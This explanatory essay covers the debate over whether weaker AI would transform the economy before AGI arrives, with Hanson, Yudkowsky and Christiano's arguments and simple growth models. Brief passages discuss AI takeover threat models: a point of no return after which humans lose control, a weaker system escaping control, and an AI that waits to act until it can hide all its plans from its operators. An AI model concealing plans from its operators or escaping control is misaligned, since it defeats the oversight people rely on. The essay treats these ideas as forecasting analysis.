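# The argument that AI would visibly transform the economy before AGI arrives

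## What the argument claims and where it came from

According to the economic-warning argument, weaker AI will visibly transform the economy before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, so people will notice AGI coming. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, from bookkeeping to scientific research. The argument concerns the early part of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. If the argument is right, governments and companies can watch the economy for signs of AGI, but otherwise AGI could be close even when economic statistics look ordinary.

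Most versions of the argument measure AI's effects by world output, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. GDP is the same measure for one country. Growth compounds, so a doubling time is often easier to picture than a percentage. At a constant annual growth rate g, output doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years. Growth of 3% a year doubles output in about 23 years. That is close to the world's present pace, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later stages of the debate, puts at one doubling every 25 years or so. At 30% a year output would double in about two years and eight months, and at 3,000% in under eleven weeks.

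### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about how machine intelligence would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. The two men agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. By Hanson's account, they disagreed most about the chance that a single program would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

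Hanson explained his doubts with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that help improve one another and keeps the gains to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help them build better tools, and first demonstrated the mouse publicly in 1968. Engelbart understood the possibilities long before most people did, but he still lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this happened because effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI develops that way, no single group can get far ahead of the rest, and the benefits should appear in many firms as the technology improves.

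Hanson still expected gradual change to be fast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, also from 2008, he expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and Yudkowsky understood him to be projecting an economy that doubles every month. Hanson doubted that there would be a "local" explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his later description of such an explosion, in which one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and use it to advance quickly.

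Yudkowsky's case rested on feedback. If an investor spends the interest on a bond every year, the total collected rises in a straight line, y = m·t. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, dy/dt = m·y and the total grows exponentially. Human brains have so far done all the research without being redesigned by it, but an AI able to rewrite its own design would use its research to improve its ability to do more. Yudkowsky expected this process either to peter out or to accelerate sharply, which he called "FOOM", because a pace that people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He thought nobody could predict the curve quantitatively.

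Hanson was not persuaded by the mathematics. He argued that dozens of factors speed one another up in real economies, and the combined result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps. A model with only two factors and nothing to slow them down can be made to produce any rate of acceleration. He also estimated that an AI would need about sixty doublings of its capability to grow from unimportance to world domination in a week. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the explosive growth would come only after some years of work had brought the AI to a critical point.

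In a short exchange near the end, Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years rather than one week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that a single project would be doing all this, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". By this reasoning, a takeoff can last for years without giving outsiders any economic warning.

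### From the missing fire alarm to "Takeoff speeds"

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that AGI has no fire alarm, by which he meant that nothing short of a working AGI will make it common knowledge that AGI is close and that acting on the fact is respectable. Signs will appear, but people will be able to dispute every one of them. AI tends to master first the tasks whose difficulty people had overestimated, so people can take each success as evidence that the task was easier than they thought. Yudkowsky thought the main lesson of Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion was that chess yields to narrow methods. Experts may do no better at judging how far away AGI is, since they go by how hard the work feels with their present tools. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky was writing about technical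 milestones. Among economic signs, a sudden doubling of world output would be much harder to explain away than a chess match, though a modest rise in productivity would not be.

By then machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, which Hanson had expected to come first. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, soon took up the case for gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that the real disagreement was about the period before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, mainly because he thought someone would build a slightly worse AGI first and it would be almost as useful. The most powerful systems would therefore emerge "in a world where crazy stuff is already happening". His test was whether world output would complete a doubling within four years before it first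 doubled within one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Christiano described the fast view as one on which weaker systems matter little compared with the "real" AGI, and annual growth goes from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky did not accept this as a description of his view. In the chat transcript that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, he said he expected growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no year of 3,000% growth. He argued that world output tends to return to its trend until something powerful enough pushes it off permanently. Growth statistics could not confirm his forecast in advance, because it implies normal growth until the end, but a large AI-driven boom before AGI would be strong evidence against it.

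### What "slow" means

The vocabulary causes a lot of confusion because a slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, is one in which AI has larger effects sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives twenty years from now in each of two worlds. In the fast-takeoff world, output grows at 3% a year throughout and ends at 1.8 times its starting level. In the slow-takeoff world, output grows at 3% a year for twelve years and then, as weaker AI spreads, at 20% a year for eight, ending at about six times its starting level. After the twelfth year, the slow-takeoff world is always the more transformed of the two.

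Yudkowsky objected that this comparison gives both worlds the same end date. People who expect a slow takeoff often expect superintelligence later too, so, counting from 2021, they predicted a longer wait for large effects than he did. This is a fair point about dates, but the economic-warning argument depends on the order of events, and large effects could come before AGI whether AGI arrives in five years or fifty. A smoother path also doesn't have to take longer, since useful weaker systems can help build their successors. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recounts years of taking "slow" to mean more calendar time before coming to a weak expectation that smooth takeoffs would be quicker on average.

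The philosopher Nick Bostrom did use the word for calendar time, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked how long the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence would take. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In the fast case, he wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of the book's account of takeoff, gives the equation behind these scenarios:

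rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI supplies much of that effort itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises too.

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI, which is roughly when AGI arrives, while Christiano is mostly concerned with the years before that. A takeoff could therefore be slow by Christiano's standard and fast by Bostrom's. For example, weaker AI could drive a decade of extraordinary growth, which would provide the economic warning, before AGI arrives and becomes superintelligent within a day.

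### Three claims and a causal chain

People often run together three claims that need separate support:

- AI capability rises continuously, so that each system is only somewhat better than the last.
- AI has large economic effects before AGI exists.
- People recognise those effects as signs that AGI is approaching.

Continuous progress in capability does not guarantee early economic effects, because usefulness can depend on a threshold. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it climbs from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the year it climbs from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky's own example was the first nuclear reactor, built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, it was an almost-critical pile of uranium, which was of little use as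 a source of power. Smooth progress can therefore have abrupt effects, though Christiano thinks the history of technology mostly favours his view that change is gradual. The second claim, that AI would transform the economy before AGI, also does not depend on the first, that progress would be continuous, because a few large jumps, each well short of AGI, could remake the economy too.

Even if AI had large economic effects, people might not recognize what was happening. Christiano thought recognition would likely accompany the economic change, writing in parentheses that "probably everyone is already freaking out" by the time very powerful AI appears. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* goes further, saying that in a slow takeoff it "will become obvious" that a frightening transformation is under way, which leaves time to test slightly-below-human systems and bring governments on board. Yudkowsky's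 counterexample was the Covid pandemic, during which, he complained, American drug regulators kept to their leisurely pace. Few officials doubted that the pandemic was happening, so it is better evidence about how people respond to a crisis than about whether they recognize one. Economic change is easier to misread. If growth rose from 3% to 5%, one observer might credit AI, another might credit an investment boom, and a third might credit AI but see it as a useful technology like electricity, without concluding that machines would soon do all cognitive work.

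A warning therefore depends on several steps, any of which can fail. A system well short of AGI might, for example, be able to prepare a company's accounts. To be useful, it has to save firms more time than they spend checking its output, and they have to trust it and connect it to their records. Its work then has to raise total output, which will rise only a little if the freed accountants find nothing productive to do or if work that AI cannot yet do limits the rest of production. The gain also has to show in data that somebody collects. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of AI progress. Finally, people have to connect the figures with AGI while they can still do something about it.

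The timing fits in one line. Let W be the date at which a weaker system can first do enough valuable work to matter. Let a be the adoption lag, the time before its use is wide enough to change economic statistics. Let d be the time people need to publish the figures and interpret them correctly, and r the time they need to act. Let P be the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. The warning is useful only if

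W + a + d + r < P.

If, for example, adoption takes five years, the data take one and a response takes two, the weaker system would have to appear more than eight years before the point of no return. The wait would be shorter if adoption were faster, or if share prices or investment moved before output did. AGI itself does not appear in the inequality. If people lose control of events before AGI exists, for instance because a weaker system has escaped their control, economic changes could be a clear warning of AGI and still come too late.

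## Why weaker systems should have large effects first

Economic changes can warn of AGI only if weaker AI does a great deal of valuable work well before AGI exists. Christiano expects this for reasons that are not specific to AI.

His essay compares weaker systems with "an incredibly intelligent AI". The economic-warning argument applies the same reasoning one level down, to AGI:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so it comes first.
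2. Many competitors are trying to make AI as useful as possible, so somebody builds and sells any weaker version that would be profitable.
3. An AI slightly worse than AGI has effects only slightly smaller than AGI's.
4. Therefore AI has very large effects before AGI exists.

Much of the detail is in the transcript that Yudkowsky and Christiano published, where Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage. In one passage, Christiano imagines someone raising $X to train an AGI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could "merely radically transform the world", because its owners would have had six months of enormous profits. The more powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that the weaker one had already changed.

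Christiano also estimated the pace. He expects AI's output in any given field to grow gradually until it matches what people produce. The time AI then takes to double its impact indicates how long takeoff will last, and he guessed about a year rather than weeks. Suppose people in some field produce a steady 100 units a year, while AI's output doubles annually. Three years before AI catches up, it produces 12.5 units. The field's total output then grows by 11% over the next year, 20% over the year after that, and 33% in the year AI catches up. Growth would therefore be visibly accelerating before AI reached parity.

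### How much worse, and how long before

The first premise is hard to deny, and Yudkowsky did not really deny it. He objected that people can nearly always find a precursor if they look hard enough, and that it may have appeared only days or hours before the technology itself. For example, the almost-critical pile of uranium at Chicago preceded the first working reactor by about an hour.

The physics of the pile shows how a smooth change can have an abrupt result. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each one causes. If k is below 1, a chain that starts with a single split dies out after an average total of

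1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

splits. The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99, and 1,000 when k is 0.999. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky's example was the gap between 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with the lower value has shrunk to about one 22,000th of its starting rate, while a reaction with the higher value has grown about 22,000-fold.

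A physicist counting neutrons could have seen this threshold approaching, because 1/(1 − k) climbs steeply as k nears 1, but there would have been no sign of it in electricity sales. If AI resembles the pile, the warning signs will be in laboratory measurements and not in the economy. The pile still took time to change the world. It went critical in December 1942, and the United States first used atomic bombs in August 1945, after a huge and secret engineering effort.

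Yudkowsky made a similar point about the Wright brothers. Their prototypes before the 1903 Flyer were gliders, not aeroplanes that flew "80% slower", and no amount of selling gliders would have shown the world what powered flight could do. However, the Flyer never stayed up for as long as a minute that year, and aeroplanes took many more years to matter much to transport, so the brothers achieved powered flight long before it was worth a lot of money.

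This fits Christiano's reply to arguments about thresholds. He thinks the important thing is whether people build the first version of a technology before or after the point where it would be a very big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before. When he and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, OpenAI's newly released code-writing model, Christiano considered it almost useless and expected it to become useful gradually. Nuclear weapons, which he regards as the biggest exception, don't follow this pattern because even a crude atomic bomb could destroy a city. AI could be another exception if a crude version could do something decisive, or if it could help refine itself much faster than engineers refined the aeroplane.

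### Whether competitors would find the weaker versions

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, is a test case for the second premise. According to Yudkowsky, it added very little to existing AI technology, yet Go-playing ability jumped above its previous trend.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump and attributed it to a change in spending. A single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, an earlier leading program, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. Progress per unit of research might look ordinary, although Christiano said he did not know the history in much detail. He expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time AGI arrives, so he does not expect it to arrive through a similar jump. It is hard to leap ahead of an industry that has already made the easy improvements. He said his view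 would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky replied that large spending on a field does not guarantee large spending on the part that turns out to matter. Companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of about fifteen people with Google's chips was trying to build a system like it. Similarly, the world could be spending a trillion dollars on AI while a small group develops the decisive prototype "off to one side". The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secret" for a fact that people could discover but few know, and Yudkowsky thought Christiano's picture left no room for secrets about how to build AGI. He accepted that AGI might turn out to come from the heavily funded work, but asked how anyone could be sure of that in advance.

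Christiano answered that an advance in general problem-solving would probably also help with the things people already do with machine learning, because "it's all the same stuff". Somebody would therefore notice that the advance was valuable before it became decisive.

Researchers can still overlook simple ideas for a long time. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of the field dismissing neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. He adds that the effect of such an oversight may depend on how ideas and computing power combine. If more computing power can substitute for a missing idea, steady growth in computing power will smooth out progress. If the two multiply each other's value, an idea discovered late, when computing power is abundant, produces a bigger jump than it would have earlier.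 Ngo suspected that AI had been moving from the first situation towards the second, as researchers relied less on specialist knowledge and more on computation.

These are good reasons to doubt that competitors will find every profitable system as soon as it becomes possible. But the economic-warning argument still holds if they miss many, because it only requires companies to find enough weaker systems to have a large combined effect. One secret would prevent a warning only if nearly all of AI's usefulness depended on it.

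### From technology to ability to impact

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the third premise, which he called "massively invalid". He argued that it treats two separate steps as one. A precursor may contain 19 of the 20 important insights behind a later AI without having 95% of its ability, and an AI with 95% of the ability may not have even 10% of the impact.

These figures imply a very steep relationship. If impact were proportional to the nth power of technology, a precursor with 95% of the technology would have 10% of the impact when

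0.95ⁿ = 0.1,

which makes n about 45. It is easier to picture a missing part on which all the others depend. An aeroplane with 19 of its 20 essential parts does not fly 95% as far. Counting insights is therefore a poor way to measure how close a precursor is, and the same goes for counting lines of code.

Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. He also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Both examples concern success within a market, where customers tend to choose the leader and a slightly worse competitor may get very few of them. The examples don't show how much a slightly worse product would be worth before the better one exists, which is the situation of a weaker AI before AGI. Yudkowsky accepted that whole industries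 sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. He could imagine a company selling a superhuman translator for six months before the end of the world, though he did not think this would double world output.

Scientific tools are a better example for him. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods. A moderate improvement in accuracy therefore made the program much more useful. Even so, both men thought in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 had not yet had much effect on the wider world.

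Sometimes the threshold comes from the conditions in which a technology is used rather than from the technology itself. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if regulators take far longer to approve it. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The most important precedent for a jump in impact is the human species. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of the environmental impact. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees are only somewhat cleverer than rhesus monkeys, but humans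 eventually developed mathematics and spaceships.

Alexander compares the 500 million years since the Cambrian period with the history of AI research since 1955. On that scale, the roughly seven million years separating humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees correspond to about one year of AI research. He calls the comparison forced, and it would be unwise to use it to predict a date. But if AI did develop this way, something with the economic value of a chimpanzee would precede AGI by about a year, which would give little warning.

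Christiano accepted that humans became powerful abruptly but disputed the reason. Natural selection did not favour the ability to do science or build technology. It favours traits that help an individual reproduce in its present surroundings, regardless of which skills would help distant descendants. An individual also gains little by passing knowledge on, even if the group gains a great deal. So simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at accumulating knowledge could have gone unused for millions of years. An ability that has not been optimised can improve very fast once it is. AI developers, by contrast, constantly optimise for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

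Alexander illustrates the idea with a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. It spends years designing better products and sells almost none of them. When it finally hires salespeople, sales shoot up, and an outsider might think the company had suddenly become brilliant. A company that cared about profit would have hired them much sooner.

Christiano added a point about how far this evidence should move anyone. Suppose that either intelligence is an ordinary technology, or it is a special one in which small improvements near the human level bring enormous gains. Let s be the probability that, if intelligence is ordinary, evolution's indifference to usefulness would produce an abrupt leap anyway. The leap we observe then had a probability of at least s if intelligence is ordinary, and at most 1 if it is special. Observing it can multiply the odds in favour of "special" by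 no more than

1/s.

The human example can at most double those odds if s is one half, but it can multiply them by up to twenty if s is one twentieth. Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low prior probability, so he was in effect arguing for a smaller s.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that chimpanzees are nearly useless for advanced work because their abilities do not generalize to new fields. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection never trained any animal in those. Humans can do it because the mental abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another turned out to work on almost everything else. Evolution produced those abilities by changing fairly few genes. Yudkowsky concludes that small design changes can open up many fields at once, whether evolution or a company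 finds them. He agreed that progress would look "at least somewhat different" when engineers are aiming at generality, but not that it would therefore be smooth.

Ngo reframed this disagreement as a question about why chimpanzees did not develop a richer culture. He gave a 45% probability that evolution was not selecting for one, and 40% that culture is not much use to a species until its other abilities are nearly human. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that the skills were too complex for chimpanzees to acquire.

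There is some evidence for a threshold. According to *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, chimpanzees maintain simple traditions, while humans keep improving what they inherit, and other species seem to rarely pass on complex skills accurately. Accuracy matters because a skill stops being passed on once a learner copies it wrongly. If each learner in a line of teachers and pupils copies the skill correctly with probability p, it reaches an average of 1/(1 − p) individuals, counting the inventor. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 to 20. The same formula applies to the pile of uranium just below its critical point.

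The simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* also showed a threshold in copying accuracy. When social learning was already common, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When most individuals began by learning alone, which the researchers considered more realistic, copying had to be nearly 100% accurate. They warned that their assumptions, which deliberately disadvantaged social learning, may exaggerate the effect. They also connected it with earlier models in which a species must cross a "fitness valley", where individuals at intermediate stages reproduce less successfully than their predecessors.

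A fitness valley partly supports both sides. It helps Christiano's case because investors can deliberately accept losses now for gains later, whereas natural selection cannot. It helps Yudkowsky's case because the halfway stages were of little use, so even a more attentive optimiser would have had nothing to sell. A reader of Ngo's post argued that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on may rise gradually even if each skill has a sharp threshold. Ngo thought this was a good point.

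In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano with an imaginary example. A physics student who turns to abstract algebra may learn it very quickly, because the student already knows a lot of mathematics from physics. The jump happens only because the student had not been trying to learn algebra before. Shah would expect gradual progress in AI even from developers as clumsy as evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness. He and Ngo also imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than that of human ancestors, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. Nobody can run this experiment, and any prediction of its result depends on the question they were debating.

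The human case shows that a small change to a mind can have an enormous effect. It is much weaker evidence that engineers looking for value would find nothing valuable before that change. Ngo mentions in a footnote that AI products differ from animals because people can make up for what an AI lacks. I find this more persuasive than either reading of evolution.

A law firm can use an AI that only drafts contracts because its lawyers can do the rest, whereas an animal with one extraordinary mental skill still has to feed and defend itself.

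### Growth on trend until the end

Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until an abrupt end follows from his view of thresholds and relies on his claim that world output tends to return to its trend. He thought an AGI able to build its own molecular machinery could depart from that trend without being forced back to it.

A simple equation expresses the tendency to return. Let xₜ be the percentage by which output exceeds its trend in year t, let sₜ be the push that AI gives it that year, and let ρ, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the previous year's excess that persists:

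xₜ = ρ·xₜ₋₁ + sₜ.

If ρ is 0.8, only a third of a single push remains after five years. A steady push of 1% a year raises output until it levels off at 5% above trend, and growth then returns to normal. But if the pushes double every year, the gap between output and trend soon doubles every year too. The tendency to return to trend therefore can't hold output down if AI's contribution keeps growing fast enough. Yudkowsky needs a separate reason to expect that contribution to stay small, and he gives two. He argues that regulation and slow adoption would block most improvements, and that AI would not be general enough to transform the economy until it was nearly able to end the world.

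The historical evidence is inconclusive. Alexander supports Christiano's gradualism with a chart of British output on which the Industrial Revolution looks like part of one smooth curve. But the Industrial Revolution barely shows on that curve, so the chart also fits the view that output stays on trend through great changes in technology.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on a result that would count against Yudkowsky. In their published exchange, Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, compared with the 3% to 4% that was then normal. Yudkowsky said this would not strictly contradict his model, but he would accept that it looked much more like Christiano's forecast coming true if the growth clearly came from AI and not from a rebound after a pandemic. Christiano conceded that such a year might come too late to be helpful.

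### What kind of technology would give a warning

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A precursor that exists for only an hour would satisfy the first, and the second becomes more plausible as more companies and money enter the field. But even if both are true, AI won't have a large early effect if it becomes useful only when it is almost AGI.

Individual tasks often do have sharp thresholds. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and nobody checks the work along the way. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 37% of the time. A small gain in reliability, to 99.9%, raises the completion rate to 90%. For a job of only ten steps, 99% reliability is enough to reach that rate. An economy contains jobs of every length, and people can check the work in many of them. As reliability improves, AI would cross the thresholds at different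 times, so its total effect could rise gradually even if it took over each job quite suddenly.

The premise holds for a technology if each piece of work it does has value without the others, customers will pay for an imperfect version, and people can cover its weaknesses. Translation and programming assistance are good candidates. The premise fails if all of a technology's uses depend on a single missing requirement, as every use of a nuclear chain reaction depends on the neutron multiplication factor, k, reaching 1. It would also fail if AI brought in modest sums from many small jobs but its large effects all depended on one further ability.

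Yudkowsky believes there is such an ingredient, which he calls the "core of generality". According to one comment in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the key disagreement is whether the main gains in early AGI systems will come from existing systems moving up their present curves or from new systems that improve along much steeper ones. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that a jump during the training of one system matters only if it makes that system much better than the one before.

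Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that large neural networks trained on huge datasets follow the gradual path somewhat more than evolution did. They pick up many shallow skills across wide areas, and some of those skills can be worth money before anything deeper exists. He thought somebody might find the deeper ingredient before the shallow skills had spread through the economy. If that takes longer, a new kind of system could still improve abruptly, but in an economy that weaker AI had already transformed.

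## The test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

If weaker AI transforms the economy before AGI arrives, growth should rise well above normal and stay there for a while. Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If it does, takeoff is slow in his sense. He expected the same pattern at lower growth rates, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

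Output that doubles in n years grows at an average annual rate of

2^(1/n) − 1.

An economy must grow about 9% a year to double in eight years, 19% to double in four, 41% to double in two, and 100% to double in one. The world economy normally grows about 3% a year.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) takes "before" to mean that the longer doubling has finished by the time the shorter one begins. If the longer doubling only had to finish before the shorter one finished, any growing economy would pass the test. Suppose output doubles between January 2040 and January 2041. By January 2041 it has more than doubled since January 2037, so it must have completed a four-year doubling slightly earlier.

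### A two-part economy

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy's output into A, the part driven by AI, and R, the rest. A starts at 0.1% of the total and grows by a constant factor g each year, while R grows by 3% a year. The table shows the growth of total output when g is 3 and when g is 10.

| Year | Total growth, AI tripling | AI's share at year's end | Total growth, AI growing tenfold | AI's share at year's end |
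|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.8% | 11.6% | 9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2% | 80% | 48% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 7% | 432% | 90% |
| 5 | 16% | 17% | – | – |
| 6 | 37% | 38% | – | – |
| 7 | 78% | 64% | – | – |
| 8 | 129% | 84% | – | – |

A one-year doubling begins when next year's total will be twice the present one:

gA + 1.03R = 2(A + R), which gives A/R = 0.97/(g − 2).

If AI's output triples every year, it has to reach 97% of the rest of the economy's output for a one-year doubling of the whole economy to begin, which happens at about year 6.4. If it grows tenfold every year, it only has to reach 12%, which happens at about year 2.1.

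The four-year doubling is complete when

A + R = 2(A/g⁴ + R/1.03⁴).

A four-year doubling is complete when AI's output reaches about 80% of the rest of the economy's. This threshold hardly depends on g, because AI's output was tiny four years earlier in both cases. The tripling economy reaches it at about year 6.25, roughly two months before its first one-year doubling begins, so it narrowly passes the test. The tenfold economy reaches it at about year 2.9, about ten months after its first one-year doubling begins, so it fails.

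Solving the two equations together gives an upper boundary of about 3.2 for AI's annual growth factor. If AI output only doubles each year, the whole economy never doubles in a single year, because the rest of it grows too slowly. In this model, a one-year doubling therefore follows a four-year doubling only if AI output grows by a factor of between 2 and 3.2 a year. Starting AI at 1% or 0.01% of output changes the dates but not this range.

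Christiano reached almost the same boundary in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. If AI can simply stand in for people and its output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100% of human output. That alone doesn't quite double total output, but a little growth in human output makes up the difference.

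When he wrote, he thought AI's economic output was more than tripling each year, which would mean a fast takeoff if nothing changed. But he expected several things to slow it down. People and AI systems would produce more together than separately, and he gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. Computers and other capital would accumulate more slowly than AI labour. Part of AI's growth came from rapidly rising investment, which gets harder to sustain as the sums get larger.

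But he also had reasons to lean the other way. If half of all AI work went into AI research, progress could speed up once AI matched the output of millions of people, long before it matched billions. He also thought the economic return to adding more AIs was still very small and would rise, so AI's economic value could accelerate even if the technology improved at a steady rate.

The model's weakest assumption is that the growth factor stays constant. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that if you extrapolate a few years of very fast growth at a company such as Tesla, it eventually takes over the world economy. A trend continues only if its cause persists, and here the cause would have to keep AI's output tripling from a thousandth of the economy to about half of it.

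### How much warning a pass provides

The tripling economy meets the test but gives people little time. Growth of 4.7% in year 3 could pass for a good year. Growth would first be hard to mistake for normal in year 4, when it reaches 7.8%, and at the end of that year the first one-year doubling is less than two and a half years away. In the tenfold economy, growth reaches 11.6% in year 2, and the explosion begins about six weeks after that year ends.

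An economy can pass the test with even less warning. If output grows at 3% a year and growth then suddenly jumps to just under 100%, it takes about ten months for output to reach twice its level of four years earlier. A one-year doubling that begins then would still satisfy the test. More than three of the four years can therefore be ordinary, leaving less than a year of warning.

The tripling economy also fails the version of the test for slower doublings, because it begins a two-year doubling at about year 4.6, before it completes an eight-year doubling at about year 5.9. Under the simplest assumptions, an economy can pass one version of the test and fail the other, although Christiano presented them as similar.

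### Historical precedents

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in n years without having previously doubled in 4n years or less. It found two. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently having never before doubled in 24,000 years or less. Farming began in about 9000 BC, near the start of that period.

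A third candidate, the doubling of output in the 300 years after 1300, turned out not to count. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list.

Christiano had described his threshold as roughly beyond any plausible historical precedent. When another participant cited the AI Impacts findings, he accepted he had been wrong and compared the threshold to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He suspected that better data would make the ancient accelerations look more gradual, but he did not think a fourfold jump would look especially strange even then.

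The data are weak. They come mostly from a 1998 series by the economist J. Bradford DeLong that goes back to one million BC. For the earliest periods, such figures are largely population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person barely changed. AI Impacts had to extrapolate for the older case. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double, so a doubling at that pace would have taken about 45,000 years. The conclusion that no 24,000-year doubling occurred is plausible, but it rests on very few observations.

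The choice of data matters for later periods too. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, two people disagree about whether growth of 0.14% a year was already high by historical standards. One suggests they may disagree because they are using different series, one for population and the other for output.

Even if the figures are right, both cases come from the spread of farming, so they are closer to one precedent than two. They would show that a jump of this size is possible, but they give little evidence about how likely one is in an economy with modern markets, where investors are looking for profitable technology.

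### What counts as output

World output combines very different goods and services, and the total depends on the prices used to value them. Suppose people spend $50 on goods that AI can make and $50 on everything else. AI makes the first group ten times cheaper, and people keep spending $50 on each. They now get ten times as much of the first group and the same amount of the second. At the old prices, output has grown from $100 to $550, a factor of 5.5. At the new prices, the original purchases would have cost $55 and the current ones cost $100, so output has grown by a factor of only about 1.8.

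If AI made the first group 10,000 times cheaper instead, output would rise about 5,000 times measured at the old prices and just under twice at the new ones. The same change could therefore count as explosive growth or as less than one doubling. Statistical agencies usually update the prices they use regularly, which avoids the most extreme results, but the answer still depends on the method.

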